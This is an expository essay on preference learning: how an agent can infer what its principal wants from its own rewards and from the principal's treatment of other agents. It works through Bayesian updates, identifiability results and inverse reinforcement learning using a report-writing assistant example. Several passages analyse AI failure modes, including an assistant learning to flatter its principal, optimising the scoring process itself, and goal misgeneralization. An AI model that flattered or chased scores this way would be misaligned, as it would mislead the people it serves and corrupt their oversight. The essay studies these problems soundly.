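# Learning what a principal wants by watching how it treats other agents

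## What an agent's own rewards leave undecided

Preference learning is the part of artificial intelligence research that studies how a machine can find out what people want from it. The person or organisation whose preferences the machine has to serve is its principal. The machine is an agent, a word that covers anything that chooses actions, including human employees. In reinforcement learning, one of the main training methods, the agent acts, receives a number called a reward that rates what it did, and shifts towards the actions that earned higher rewards. The result is a policy, a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each situation, or how likely it is to take each one.

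An agent's own rewards are the obvious evidence of what its principal wants. But many principals have several agents, and an agent can often see how the others behave and which of them the principal rewards or corrects, and read what people have written about these interactions. New employees learn a good deal about an employer this way before they get any feedback of their own. How useful this evidence is to a machine depends on what its own rewards leave undecided.

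An agent's own rewards do not fully settle what its principal wants, because a reward is only evidence of a preference. A preference ranks outcomes, while a reward is a mark given to one piece of work. That mark depends on the preference, but also on what the person marking noticed, how much time she had, and the software that converted her judgement into a number. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) distinguishes a true reward function r*, which expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes, from a proxy r̂, which comes from fitting a model to a record of someone's choices between pairs of behaviours. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that even a reward function a designer writes deliberately is just an observation about what she wants, and that an agent should interpret it in light of the situations she had in mind when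 she wrote it.

### Two hundred reports

Suppose an assistant writes reports for the director of a small firm, on questions such as whether a rival is about to cut its prices. The director usually has a view before she asks. She skims each report, a program checks that the cited sources exist, and a scoring process combines the two into a reward of 1 or 0. The assistant has written 200 reports, and the director's view happened to be right on all 200 questions. The 160 reports that got the facts right therefore agreed with her, and each earned a 1. In the other 40, the assistant got the facts wrong and so contradicted her, earning a 0 each time.

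Under hypothesis T, the principal wants accurate reports. Under hypothesis P, she wants reports that confirm what she already thinks. Under hypothesis G, the assistant should simply produce whatever the scoring process marks highly.

| Report | Number so far | Reward received | Expected under T | Expected under P | Expected under G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and agreeable | 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | whatever the process gives |
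| Inaccurate and disagreeable | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | whatever the process gives |
| Accurate and disagreeable | 0 | none yet | 1 | 0 | whatever the process gives |
| Inaccurate and agreeable | 0 | none yet | 0 | 1 | whatever the process gives |

T, P and G are preference hypotheses, candidate accounts of what the principal wants, and the 200 rewards fit all three. To weigh them, the assistant needs an observation model, an assumption about how likely each reward is under each hypothesis. Say the scoring process gives the wrong mark one time in twenty. By Bayes' rule, and with r₁ to r₂₀₀ for the rewards,

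Pr(T | record) / Pr(P | record) = Pr(T) / Pr(P) × the product over all i of Pr(rᵢ | T) / Pr(rᵢ | P).

An accurate and agreeable report earns a 1 with probability 0.95 under both T and P, so it multiplies the odds in favour of T by 1. Each of the 40 failures also has a factor of 1, so the 200 reports together leave the assistant's odds unchanged. Two thousand more reports of the same kind would not change them either. A single accurate report that contradicted the director and still earned a 1 would multiply the odds in favour of T by 0.95/0.05, or 19.

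G is harder to rule out. It predicts the same marks as T when combined with the belief that the process tracks accuracy, and the same marks as P when combined with the belief that the process tracks agreement. Few directors want high marks for their own sake, but no mark could count against the idea that a director does.

### Where the rewards run out

Some situations have never come up. For example, none of the 200 reports touched on anyone's private life. If the director next asks why a colleague took medical leave, she may want the full facts, or she may want private details left out. The 200 rewards would have been the same either way, and more reports about a rival's prices will not show which she wants.

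Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built their method around a case of this kind. A designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly, staying on dirt paths and off the grass, and she writes a reward function for this without thinking of lava. Their observation model assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward function the better the behaviour it produces in the environment she designed it for, judged by her true preferences. That environment contains no lava, so she would be equally likely to write this function whether she wanted to avoid lava or was indifferent to it. A robot that reasons this way is therefore uncertain about her preference, and if it also plans cautiously, it drives around the lava. In their gridworld experiments, this worked much better than taking the written reward literally, but it does not tell the robot whether the designer minds lava.

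Language-model training has the same gap. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) considers models that learn from rewards a program can check, and constructs two policies that are both optimal and behave identically on every answer format in the training set. When a request specifies a format that wasn't in training, one policy follows it and the other answers in an old format. The training objective doesn't favor either policy, though a particular algorithm may well tend to find the better one.

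*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses an argument by Krakovna and Kramar, who ask what an agent will do outside its training data if it is equally likely to learn any reward function that performs optimally in training. They construct a setting in which most such functions would not favor shutdown. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that these functions are equally likely. Counting the hypotheses that fit a record gives a probability only if we also assume a prior, which the record does not supply.

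In the medical-leave case, a feature is missing from the record, whereas T and P differ over two features that appear in the record 200 times, always together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a video-game experiment with this second structure. An agent earned a reward if and only if it collected a coin, but the coin's position was closely correlated with the end of the level during training, and the agent learned to head for the end of the level. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization because the reward was correct but the agent learned the wrong goal. When the reward itself doesn't match what the designer wants, they call it goal misspecification.

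Caution helps less here. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' test environments, two sensors that always agreed in training disagree about some squares, and the robot heads for a target on which both agree. The assistant could likewise write only reports that are both accurate and agreeable to the director, but no such report exists for a question on which the director is wrong.

The assistant could also write one accurate, unwelcome report and see how it is rewarded. A reasoner that trusted its observation model would learn a lot from that one reward, as the factor of 19 shows. Ordinary training is less sensitive. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a training situation non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for a proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Such situations never produce a training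 signal against the proxy. The paper also proves that a few distinguishing situations may not be enough. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, let α be the share of distinguishing situations in training and ε how far below the best possible score training stops. If α is no larger than ε, some policy passes as good enough in training but pursues the proxy after deployment. If the director were wrong on one question in 200, an assistant that always agreed with her would lose at most 0.005 of reward per report on average, which is easy to miss.

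Their experiments measured how often training must include cases that distinguish the intended goal from a similar one. In one set of small mazes, the cheese nearly always lay in the top left corner, so a simulated mouse that went to the corner nearly always reached the cheese. Training on randomly drawn mazes produced corner-seeking mice until about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. A task with keys and chests also needed about 10%, while one with cheese on a dish needed only about 1%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did better with an adversary that picks the mazes where the current policy falls furthest short of the best attainable score. Their strongest version, which knew the best attainable score exactly, led to the intended goal at every non-zero share they tried, down to one maze in 100,000. When there were no distinguishing mazes, the adversary had to be able to create some.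 For the assistant, someone would have to look for questions on which the director is wrong. The approach also assumes that the rewards in those cases are reliable.

That assumption is doubtful in exactly the case that separates T from P. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study reward models, the programs that learn from human comparisons to score a language model's answers. When a user holds a false belief, only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting answer can shift the reward for one relative to the other. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per question, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Because they had instructed a model to produce both kinds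 of answer, the figure describes how reward models score staged replies, not how often flattery is rewarded in everyday use, but P remains plausible.

The people who made those comparisons may want agreement, or they may want the truth but make mistakes because an answer is pleasant to read or because they share the user's error. Shapira and colleagues discuss both kinds of reason, and an agent that sees only the resulting numbers cannot tell which applies. The director's skimming raises the same problem. If the assistant writes its accurate, unwelcome report and gets a 0, P may be true, or T may be true and she disliked the first paragraph and stopped reading.

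*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows that the same observed rewards can be consistent with opposite goals. It models the observed reward as a true reward, between 0 and 1 for each state of the world, altered by a corruption function. If every true reward x is replaced with 1 − x, and the corruption function with one that first undoes this change, the agent observes the same rewards even though its true goal has been reversed. The paper uses this to show that if every true reward and every corruption is possible, no policy can guarantee a worst-case shortfall smaller than half that of the worst policy. Its example is a house robot that gets full reward in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. The robot may suspect the shower reward and bake cakes for reward instead, but on the same evidence the cake reward could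 be the faulty one.

The theorem allows any kind of corruption, but no one believes a real scoring process could be corrupted in just any way. Everitt and colleagues therefore spell out assumptions, for instance that some states are certainly free of corruption and that at most a fixed number of the others are affected. They find that even under these assumptions, an agent that does Bayesian reasoning about the corruption can come close to the worst possible result. More rewards from the same process don't solve the assistant's problem, because each one depends on the same skim and source-checking program.

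### What unlimited data would settle

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the general theory. A preference is identifiable from a kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it, up to differences that do not matter. They treat a data source as a function f that takes the true reward function R and returns what the learner sees in the limit of infinite data. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no quantity of such data can tell R₁ from R₂, and the reward function is only partially identifiable. Whether this does any harm depends on the later use, which they write as a second function g, for example the function that returns the best policy for a given reward. The data suffice for that use if

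f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

T and P produce the same rewards on questions where the director is right. If the assistant only ever faces such questions, it should give the same reports under either, and it never needs to find out which is true. The ambiguity matters once it faces a question the director gets wrong.

Much of their paper catalogues harmless and harmful ambiguities. The best-known harmless one is potential shaping, which takes any function Φ that assigns a number to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the agent's discount factor for each step. What is added on entering a state is subtracted on leaving it, so over a whole course of action the additions cancel except for a term fixed by the starting state, and the best policy stays the best. An observer of expert behaviour can therefore never rule such changes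 out. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates this as a theorem: however rich the data, behaviour fixes a reward that depends on states and actions only up to shaping. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) notes that the ambiguity carries over to games with several players.

Noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones, which show only the order of the options. If a judge errs more often the closer two options are in value, the error rate also shows how far apart they are. In a fixed environment, the ambiguity of most data sources doesn't prevent someone from finding an optimal policy.

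This no longer holds when the environment changes. Suppose an observer sees a colleague choose to send off reports that reach the director half the time and her deputy half the time. At best, the choice reveals the average value of sending. A value of 1 for reaching the director and 0 for the deputy fits, and so does the reverse. If the office later routes every report to the deputy, sending is worth 0 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for any values one chooses, some reward function compatible with the old data takes those values wherever the new environment's dynamics differ from the old. Their theorem assumes that rewards depend on the outcome of an action as well as on the action. Even if the environment stays the same, Skalse and Abate find in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential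 Discounting* that behaviour alone is in general not enough to identify the correct optimal policy when the observed person does not discount the future at a constant rate, as people often do not.

These results mostly concern demonstrations and comparisons. The assistant has more information, because it receives a numerical reward for every report it writes. One of the theorems covers a learner that sees the exact total reward of every course of action open to it from the start. This leaves two things undetermined: a restricted form of shaping, and the reward for anything the learner could never reach. For the assistant, the shaping disappears, because each report is a single step from a start to an end and the theorem holds Φ at zero at both. The assistant therefore knows the rewards for the reports it has written, but its finite record leaves the rewards for all other reports undetermined,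 as if they were unreachable. It also cannot be sure that the numbers express what the director wants. The theorem does not address this uncertainty, since it takes the numbers to be the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that two data sources together are strictly less ambiguous than either alone if each resolves something the other leaves open. Most of the sources they studied leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, and they suggest that data from several environments look more promising. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives a small example with two gridworlds that have the same features and true reward but different layouts. Optimal behaviour in one layout leaves a strictly larger set of rewards possible than optimal behaviour in the other, so a learner that has seen only the less informative layout can rule out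 more rewards by observing behaviour in the second.

### Evidence from other agents

Other agents serving the same principal often work in different circumstances, so they may provide evidence that an agent's own rewards do not. Everitt and colleagues propose a similar idea for dealing with faulty rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so a fault there distorts its only evidence about the state. They recommend decoupled learning, in which the agent can also get evidence about a state from elsewhere, such as from stories. This helps as long as the same fault does not distort the other evidence too.

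Suppose the director also has a second assistant, whose questions include some that the director is wrong about. The first assistant, which is trying to learn her preferences, is now an observer, and the second is an observed agent.

An assistant may see what a second assistant does, such as filing a report that contradicts the director. Behaviour that an observer can learn from is a demonstration, whether or not anyone meant it to teach. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour by assuming that the agent pursues that reward. The inference depends on this assumption, which here requires the second assistant to have some idea of what the director wants.

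The observer may see how the director responds. Her treatment of the second assistant includes rewards, punishments, corrections and deliberate inaction, such as reading an unwelcome report and letting it stand. A correction shows what the second assistant should have done instead. For example, she might send the report back with a figure changed or a gloomy paragraph struck out. Because the treatment comes from the director herself, the observer need not assume that the second assistant understands her, but it does have to work out what she was reacting to.

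The observer may also find written records, such as minutes, a handbook, or a former employee's account of why the director dismissed a forecaster who brought only good news. These can cover people and situations that the observer will never see, but it must rely on whoever wrote them.

All of this evidence is less direct than being told. If the director writes to the observer, "I want the facts even when I won't like them", the observer may doubt her sincerity or self-knowledge, but it doesn't have to infer the preference from her conduct. When she corrects the second assistant, she is addressing that assistant, so the observer has to work out which preferences would make the correction likely. Written records come closest to telling, and some state preferences outright, but people wrote them for other readers and purposes.

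Learning what a principal wants in this way also differs from plain imitation, because an imitator copies the observed agent's policy and needs no view about why that policy is good. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* describes imitation as extracting a policy that belongs to fixed incentives. Copying that policy causes trouble when the incentives differ. Suppose the second assistant sets out every forecast in a table because its reports go on to the accounts department. An observer that copies it will fill its own reports with tables for readers who have no use for them, while an observer that infers the reason will leave the tables out and keep whatever it has learned about the director. Repeating whatever earned another agent a reward is also copying, and it fails when the reward depended on something in that agent's job that the observer's job lacks.

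## The argument that watching others can settle the question

An observer can work out why the director treats the second assistant as she does and apply that reason to its own reports, instead of copying that assistant. The argument that the observer will learn what she wants this way has four premises.

1. The same preferences govern how the principal treats the observer and how she treats the other agents.
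2. The other agents meet situations in which the observer's remaining hypotheses disagree.
3. The observer knows well enough how the principal's treatment of an agent depends on her preferences.
4. The errors in her treatment of the others are not the errors in the observer's own rewards.

Therefore, watching the others narrows the observer's hypotheses towards the truth.

The observer can change its beliefs without all four premises being true. Premise 2 has to be true, because otherwise nothing would distinguish the hypotheses. The observer must also believe something like premises 1 and 3, or it would have no reason to connect a note on a colleague's report with its own work, but both of those beliefs can be wrong. If the director wants accuracy from her forecasters and flattery from her speechwriters, a speechwriter that watches how she treats a forecaster will wrongly conclude that she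 wants accuracy from it too.

The observer can learn the truth only if premises 1 and 3 are at least roughly right, and this is where premise 4 matters. Suppose the director stops reading any report whose first paragraph annoys her, and the observer has not allowed for this. If she does the same with the second assistant's reports, that assistant's low marks will make the observer more confident in a mistake it had already made. An observer that knew exactly how she errs could correct for it, so premise 4 protects against whatever the observer gets wrong under premise 3.

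### When an observation helps

As with the 200 rewards, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they give to what the observer sees. So an observation o helps if and only if

Pr(o | h₁) ≠ Pr(o | h₂) for some two surviving hypotheses h₁ and h₂.

How striking an observation is doesn't affect how well it distinguishes T from P. Suppose the second assistant predicts a price cut by a rival. The director is sure there will be none, and she is right. She shouts about the report loudly enough for the whole floor to hear and takes the assistant off the project. Under T she is angry because the report was false, and under P because it contradicted her. People remember such an outburst because it is rare, but if its probability is 0.02 under both hypotheses, seeing it leaves the odds between them unchanged.

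A week later the second assistant reports, correctly, that sales will miss the director's own forecast. She initials the report and adds it, with a dozen others, to the papers for the next board meeting. If she would do that with probability 0.6 under T and 0.02 under P, the odds in favour of T rise by a factor of 30. An observer who had given T a probability of 0.5 would now give it 0.97.

### One correction, worked through

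The observer's 200 reports included none that was inaccurate and agreeable. Suppose the second assistant writes one. It confirms the director's view that a rival is losing customers, and it is false. She sends it back with the right figure written in. Say she would correct such a report with probability 0.8 under T and 0.1 under P, since even a director who likes agreement might fix an error that a client could spot. From even odds, the new probability of T is its share of the total chance of a correction:

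Pr(T | correction) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.40 / 0.45 ≈ 0.89.

The starting point matters as well. An observer that gave T a probability of only 0.1 beforehand would end at 0.47.

If the director had let the report stand, that would also have been evidence. The factor would have been 0.2/0.9, and belief in T would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.18. This happens in one case out of five even if T is true, so a single observation can easily mislead the observer. The argument's conclusion is about the long run. If T is true and the two probabilities are right, each report of this kind multiplies the odds in favour of T by about 3.9 on average (the geometric mean), so an occasional silence has little lasting effect.

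Watching others may take a long time to settle the question. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) considers two possible reward functions that differ only on a share α of situations, in which the feedback is also biased. The evidence from n queries for telling the two apart is at most n × α × a factor that depends on the size of the bias, so halving α halves this limit. If one in 50 of the second assistant's reports is both agreeable and false, the observer will have to follow about 50 reports to see one that provides this kind of evidence.

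The correction can also count against G, the hypothesis about high marks, even though no mark could. If the scoring process had given the false report a 1, a director who only wanted high marks would have had no reason to send it back.

### Where the probabilities come from

So far the figures of 0.8 and 0.1 have come from nowhere. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a general way to derive such figures. They treat what a person does as a choice from a set of options, which she makes more or less rationally in light of what she wants. The observer has to specify the options, and what behaviour by the agent each option leads to. The probability that she picks option c is then

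Pr(c | h) = exp(β × V_h(c)) / the sum over all options c′ of exp(β × V_h(c′)),

where V_h(c) is the value, under hypothesis h, of the behaviour that c leads to. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always takes the best one. Economists and psychologists have long used this rule, which they call Boltzmann rationality, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes it as still the standard model of human decisions in this field.

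Many of the choices that Jeon and colleagues discuss aren't meant to teach anyone. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot can infer that she preferred stopping it to letting it do whatever it was about to do. A clean carpet next to a worn path suggests that people have been avoiding the carpet. In these examples, the robot learns from the people it will serve. To apply the model to how a director treats a colleague, the observer works out what each of the director's options would have meant for the colleague's report, then relies on premise 1 to apply the result to its own report.

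With two options, correcting a report or letting it stand, the formula depends only on how much better correcting is. At β = 1, a probability of 0.8 means that correcting is worth 1.39 more than letting the report stand, and a probability of 0.1 means that it is worth 2.20 less. Correcting takes the director a few minutes either way, and under P it also replaces something she liked with something she didn't. With these values fixed, changing β gives the following probabilities.

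| β | Chance of correction under T | Chance of correction under P | Belief in T after a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The same correction can thus mean nothing or nearly settle the matter, depending on how reliable the observer takes the director to be.

The observer also needs to know which options the principal had, and Jeon and colleagues warn that it may get these wrong when nobody has stated them. Suppose the second assistant's false report had already gone to the client by the time the director read it. She could no longer correct it, so her silence is not evidence for or against T. An observer that doesn't know the report had gone out will mistakenly lower its probability for T to 0.18.

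Jeon and colleagues combine observations by multiplying their probabilities, whether the observations are corrections, rewards, demonstrations or a mix. Two corrections would multiply the odds by 64 and raise the observer's probability from 0.5 to 0.98. The multiplication is valid only if the observations are independent given the preferences. If impatience led the director to give low marks to both the observer and its colleague, premise 4 fails, and the two marks are closer to one observation than to two.

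Some observation models also limit what the observer can ever learn. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a predictor that sees another agent's actions, but not its rewards, while that agent is still learning. If the predictor can assume only that the agent's average shortfall from the best fixed choice shrinks to zero, it can learn which action is best, but they prove that no method is guaranteed to recover how good the other actions are. If the agent instead follows the Boltzmann rule with increasingly accurate estimates, the predictor can also learn the other actions' values from the agent's continuing mistakes, just as it could from a judge's errors in noisy comparisons.

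### When the observation model is wrong

Suppose T is true, but the director is busy and corrects only 30% of the agreeable, false reports she gets. The observer still expects her to correct 80% under T and 10% under P, so the observed rate is closer to what it expects under P. Each case multiplies the odds in favour of T by 0.65 on average, and after 20 cases with the typical 6 corrections, the observer believes P at odds of more than 5,000 to 1. With these assumptions, any true correction rate below about 42% eventually leads the observer to the wrong answer, even though it applies Bayes' rule correctly.

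This is an instance of a general result. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) explains that, under standard conditions, a reasoner whose model is correct concentrates on the true hypothesis as data accumulate. If the model is wrong, the reasoner concentrates on whichever hypothesis is closest to the process that produced the data, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. More data reduces the effect of a bad prior, but generally doesn't fix a bad observation model or a list of hypotheses that leaves out the true one.

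One remedy that Jewson reviews is to raise each probability Pr(o | h) to a power w below 1 before updating. With w = 0.5, the correction multiplies the odds by 2.8 instead of 8, and belief in T rises to 0.74. This would keep the observer from becoming so sure so quickly. It wouldn't fix the observer's mistake about the busy director, though, because w shrinks the evidence for T and the evidence for P in the same proportion, so the observer would still favor P.

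No observer will have a perfect model of a person. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a complete account of how preferences relate to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether a nearly correct model is good enough.

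Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one result on each side. When actions are continuous, they can construct, for any set of observed actions, a person who behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes but whose true reward is very far from the one the observer infers. The construction is contrived, because the person departs from the observer's model on precisely the actions the observer happened to see. Their second theorem rules such people out by assuming that the probabilities of actions vary smoothly with the reward, so that an action which becomes less attractive as some part of the reward grows doesn't later become attractive again. The expected squared error in the inferred reward is then at most a constant times the average divergence between the person's actual behavior and the observer's model of it.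 In gridworlds and a lunar-landing game, with simulated biases and with real human demonstrations, small errors in the model did not produce large errors in the inferred reward.

This is good news for an observer whose model is slightly off, and it suggests that improving the model is worth the effort. But mistaking a rate of 30% for one of 80% is a large error. In the experiments of *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed the inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one gridworld, a short-sighted person takes a nearby reward because she doesn't see a better one farther ahead. An observer that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good, a mistake it would avoid if it knew she was short-sighted.

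Two papers offer ways to get closer to premise 3. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning the link between behaviour and reward from tasks whose rewards are already known. The observer could do something similar by checking how often the director corrects misspelled client names, which she presumably wants right under both T and P. If it had found a rate of 30%, it would have known that she lets many errors through. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* suggests varying β instead of keeping it fixed, so that choices likely to reflect a bias count for less. An observer that set β near zero for the director's busiest days would rightly learn little from her silence on those days.

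### Watching compared with experimenting

The observer could also run its own experiment by writing one accurate report that contradicts the director. Jeon and colleagues propose that a robot choose what to ask a person by expected information gain, the average amount by which the answer would reduce its uncertainty. If T and P start out equally likely, settling which is right takes one bit. If the scoring process really is wrong only one time in twenty, the observer's experiment would supply 0.71 bits on average. Seeing how the director treats one agreeable, false report by the second assistant supplies 0.40 bits, and seeing three supplies 0.75, provided that her responses are independent given her preferences. Watching three such cases therefore gives slightly more information than one experiment. If such cases make up one report in 50, the observer would need to follow about 150 reports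 to see three.

Following reports takes little effort, however, and experiments can do harm. If P is true, the observer loses a reward and annoys the director by giving the unwelcome report. Experimenting is worse in the case of the colleague's medical leave, because the observer would have to disclose the private details to learn whether the director wanted them left out. If the second assistant has already made that mistake, the observer can learn from the director's response without repeating it.

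Researchers who study human and animal learning make much the same case. TECFA's *Social Learning Theory (A. Bandura)*, a page from an educational-technology unit at the University of Geneva, quotes the psychologist Albert Bandura, who wrote in 1977 that learning only from the effects of one's own actions would be "exceedingly laborious, not to mention hazardous". *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* gives the example of a forager who has to tell safe mushrooms from poisonous ones, and who might die before trial and error taught her the difference. But animals that learn from others may act on outdated or irrelevant information, as *Predation selection impacts social information use in guppies (Poecilia reticulata)* notes. Likewise, the director may have changed her mind since she made the corrections the observer is reading about.

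Watching others has another advantage if the observer already habitually agrees with the principal. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) models an agent that learns only from the results of its own actions and whose possible models of the world are all incomplete. It shows that such an agent can settle into flattery permanently, because flattering produces feedback that best fits a mistaken belief, and flattering is the best action given that belief. An assistant that always agrees with the director never sees how she treats accurate, unwelcome reports. A second assistant with different habits can supply those cases, but they help only if the observer is able to consider the right hypothesis.

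An observer who only watches can't choose the cases. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows how much that choice can help. The learner in the paper watches an agent that behaves optimally, but it can decide which environments to put the agent in. If it can set up any environment with the same states and actions, it can identify the reward function up to its scale and a constant added to every reward, which is as much as behaviour can reveal. The number of environments it needs grows only logarithmically. The exception is an agent that is indifferent to everything, since it might behave in any way. If the learner has to pick from a limited list, the simple rule of taking the most informative environment at each step does nearly as well as the best possible selection.

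Amin and Singh's learner never acts in these environments itself, so an observer can choose the cases it watches. If the observer has some say in how the office shares out its work, it could suggest that the second assistant take the questions on which the director is likely to be wrong. The informative cases would then come sooner, but they could still do harm. If the observer hands the question about medical leave to the second assistant, that assistant may disclose the colleague's illness.

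## What other agents' behaviour shows about the principal

An observer can often see a colleague's work but not how the principal responded to it. Suppose the second assistant's reports are in a shared folder without marks or comments, and they nearly always contradict the director on questions where she is wrong. To learn what the director wants, the observer has to work out what the second assistant is aiming for, and then what that aim implies about the director's wishes.

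More reports help only with working out the aim. Suppose the observer has read enough of them to be certain that the second assistant aims at accuracy. Let q be the probability that the assistant's aim follows the director's preference, and suppose that otherwise it is equally likely to aim at accuracy or at agreement, whatever she wants. An aim of accuracy then has probability (1 + q)/2 under T and (1 − q)/2 under P, so an observer that began with even odds ends with

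Pr(T | the assistant aims at accuracy) = (1 + q)/2.

If q is 0.8, this probability is 0.9, and if q is 0.2, it is 0.6. A thousand more reports by the same assistant would not change either figure. Reports by other assistants could, but only if those assistants acquired their aims independently, so three copies of one trained system count as one assistant. Three independent assistants, all aiming at accuracy and each with a q of 0.8, would bring the odds to 729 to 1.

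An agent that serves itself has a low q. A colleague who hopes to move to the accounts department may write scrupulous forecasts because the accountants read them, whatever the director likes. Bad training also lowers q. The video-game agent that headed for the end of the level instead of the coin did so skilfully, and anyone watching would have concluded that its designers wanted it to finish the level. If the second assistant learned from the director's hurried marks, its habits show what those marks rewarded, which the observer partly knew already.

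### From behaviour to aim

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's aims from its behaviour. In its basic form, the observer assumes that the agent always acts optimally and looks for reward functions that would make this true. In each state, the action the agent chose must lead to at least as much long-run reward as any other action. Many reward functions usually pass this test. One that gives every state the same reward always passes, because it makes all actions equally good. Amin and Singh describe an early rule for choosing among the functions that pass, which favours the one that makes the observed actions better than the next-best actions by the widest margin. This rule selects a reward function but gives no particular reason to think it is the true one.

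An agent that sometimes takes the second-best action reveals more. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that maximise their reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices varied. The bonus is a number λ times the entropy of the choices, a standard measure of how spread out they are. The best policy for such an agent is

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ),

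where Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the long-run value of being in that state. This is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1/λ, applied to long-run values. The observer can estimate π by counting how often the agent takes each action, and the frequencies show how much better one action is than another.

Even perfect knowledge of π leaves the reward open. Cao and colleagues prove that, for any values V one cares to assign to the states, exactly one reward function produces the observed behaviour:

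R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ × the expected value of V in the next state.

Behaviour gives only the logarithm of the agent's action probabilities. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, leaving n degrees of freedom in the rewards. This ambiguity arises because the agent's choice depends on the sum of an action's immediate reward and the value of where it leads.

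### An archive as a means or an end

Suppose the second assistant can either write quick reports every week or spend one week building an archive of checked sources and write reports from it afterwards. It builds the archive. The observer considers two reward functions. Under R, the archive is valuable only because it makes later reports better. Under R′, the director wants an archive, and the reports written from it are no better than quick ones.

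| What the assistant does in a week | Reward under R | Reward under R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Writes quick reports without an archive | 2 | 2 |
| Builds the archive | 0 | 9 |
| Writes reports from the archive | 3 | 2 |
| Abandons the archive | 0 | −10 |

The columns differ by potential shaping, R′ = R + γΦ(next state) − Φ(state). Here γ = 0.9, and Φ is 10 when there is an archive and 0 when there isn't. Building the archive adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward, and each week spent writing from it adds 9 − 10 = −1. An assistant with a discount factor of 0.9 will therefore behave identically under R and R′.

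A third assistant has an even chance each week of moving to other work for good, so it should count next week's rewards at half their value (a discount factor of 0.5). The totals from a start without an archive are as follows.

| Plan | R, γ = 0.9 | R′, γ = 0.9 | R, γ = 0.5 | R′, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write quick reports for ever | 20 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Build the archive, then write from it | 27 | 27 | 3 | 11 |

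At 0.5 the additions no longer cancel, so each week that ends with an archive in place keeps a surplus of (0.9 − 0.5) × 10 = 4 under R′. The third assistant will build the archive if the director wants one for its own sake, but not if she only wants better reports. If it keeps writing quick reports, the observer can reject R′. This matters to an observer that is also on a short assignment and has to decide whether to start an archive.

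Cao and colleagues say that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume that the agent cares only about the present. An observer using such a method would see the second assistant build the archive and conclude that the director values archives.

### What two colleagues can settle together

Cao and colleagues prove that if two agents share a reward function but differ suitably in their discount factors or in the effects of their actions, their policies together determine the reward up to a harmless constant added to every entry. The third assistant can therefore do more than rule out one rival hypothesis.

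In the archive example, a change to the rewards that cannot be detected from either assistant's behaviour must be a shaping change at both discount factors, 0.9 and 0.5. Let a and b be the values of Φ without and with an archive in the 0.9 version, and a′ and b′ the corresponding values in the 0.5 version. Writing quick reports leaves the assistant without an archive, so its reward changes by −0.1a in the first version and −0.5a′ in the second. These must be equal, so a = 5a′. Writing from the archive gives b = 5b′ in the same way. For building the archive, 0.9b − a must equal 0.5b′ − a′, and substituting gives b′ = a′. All four rewards therefore change by the same amount, so the two assistants' behaviour together determines the rewards up to an added constant.

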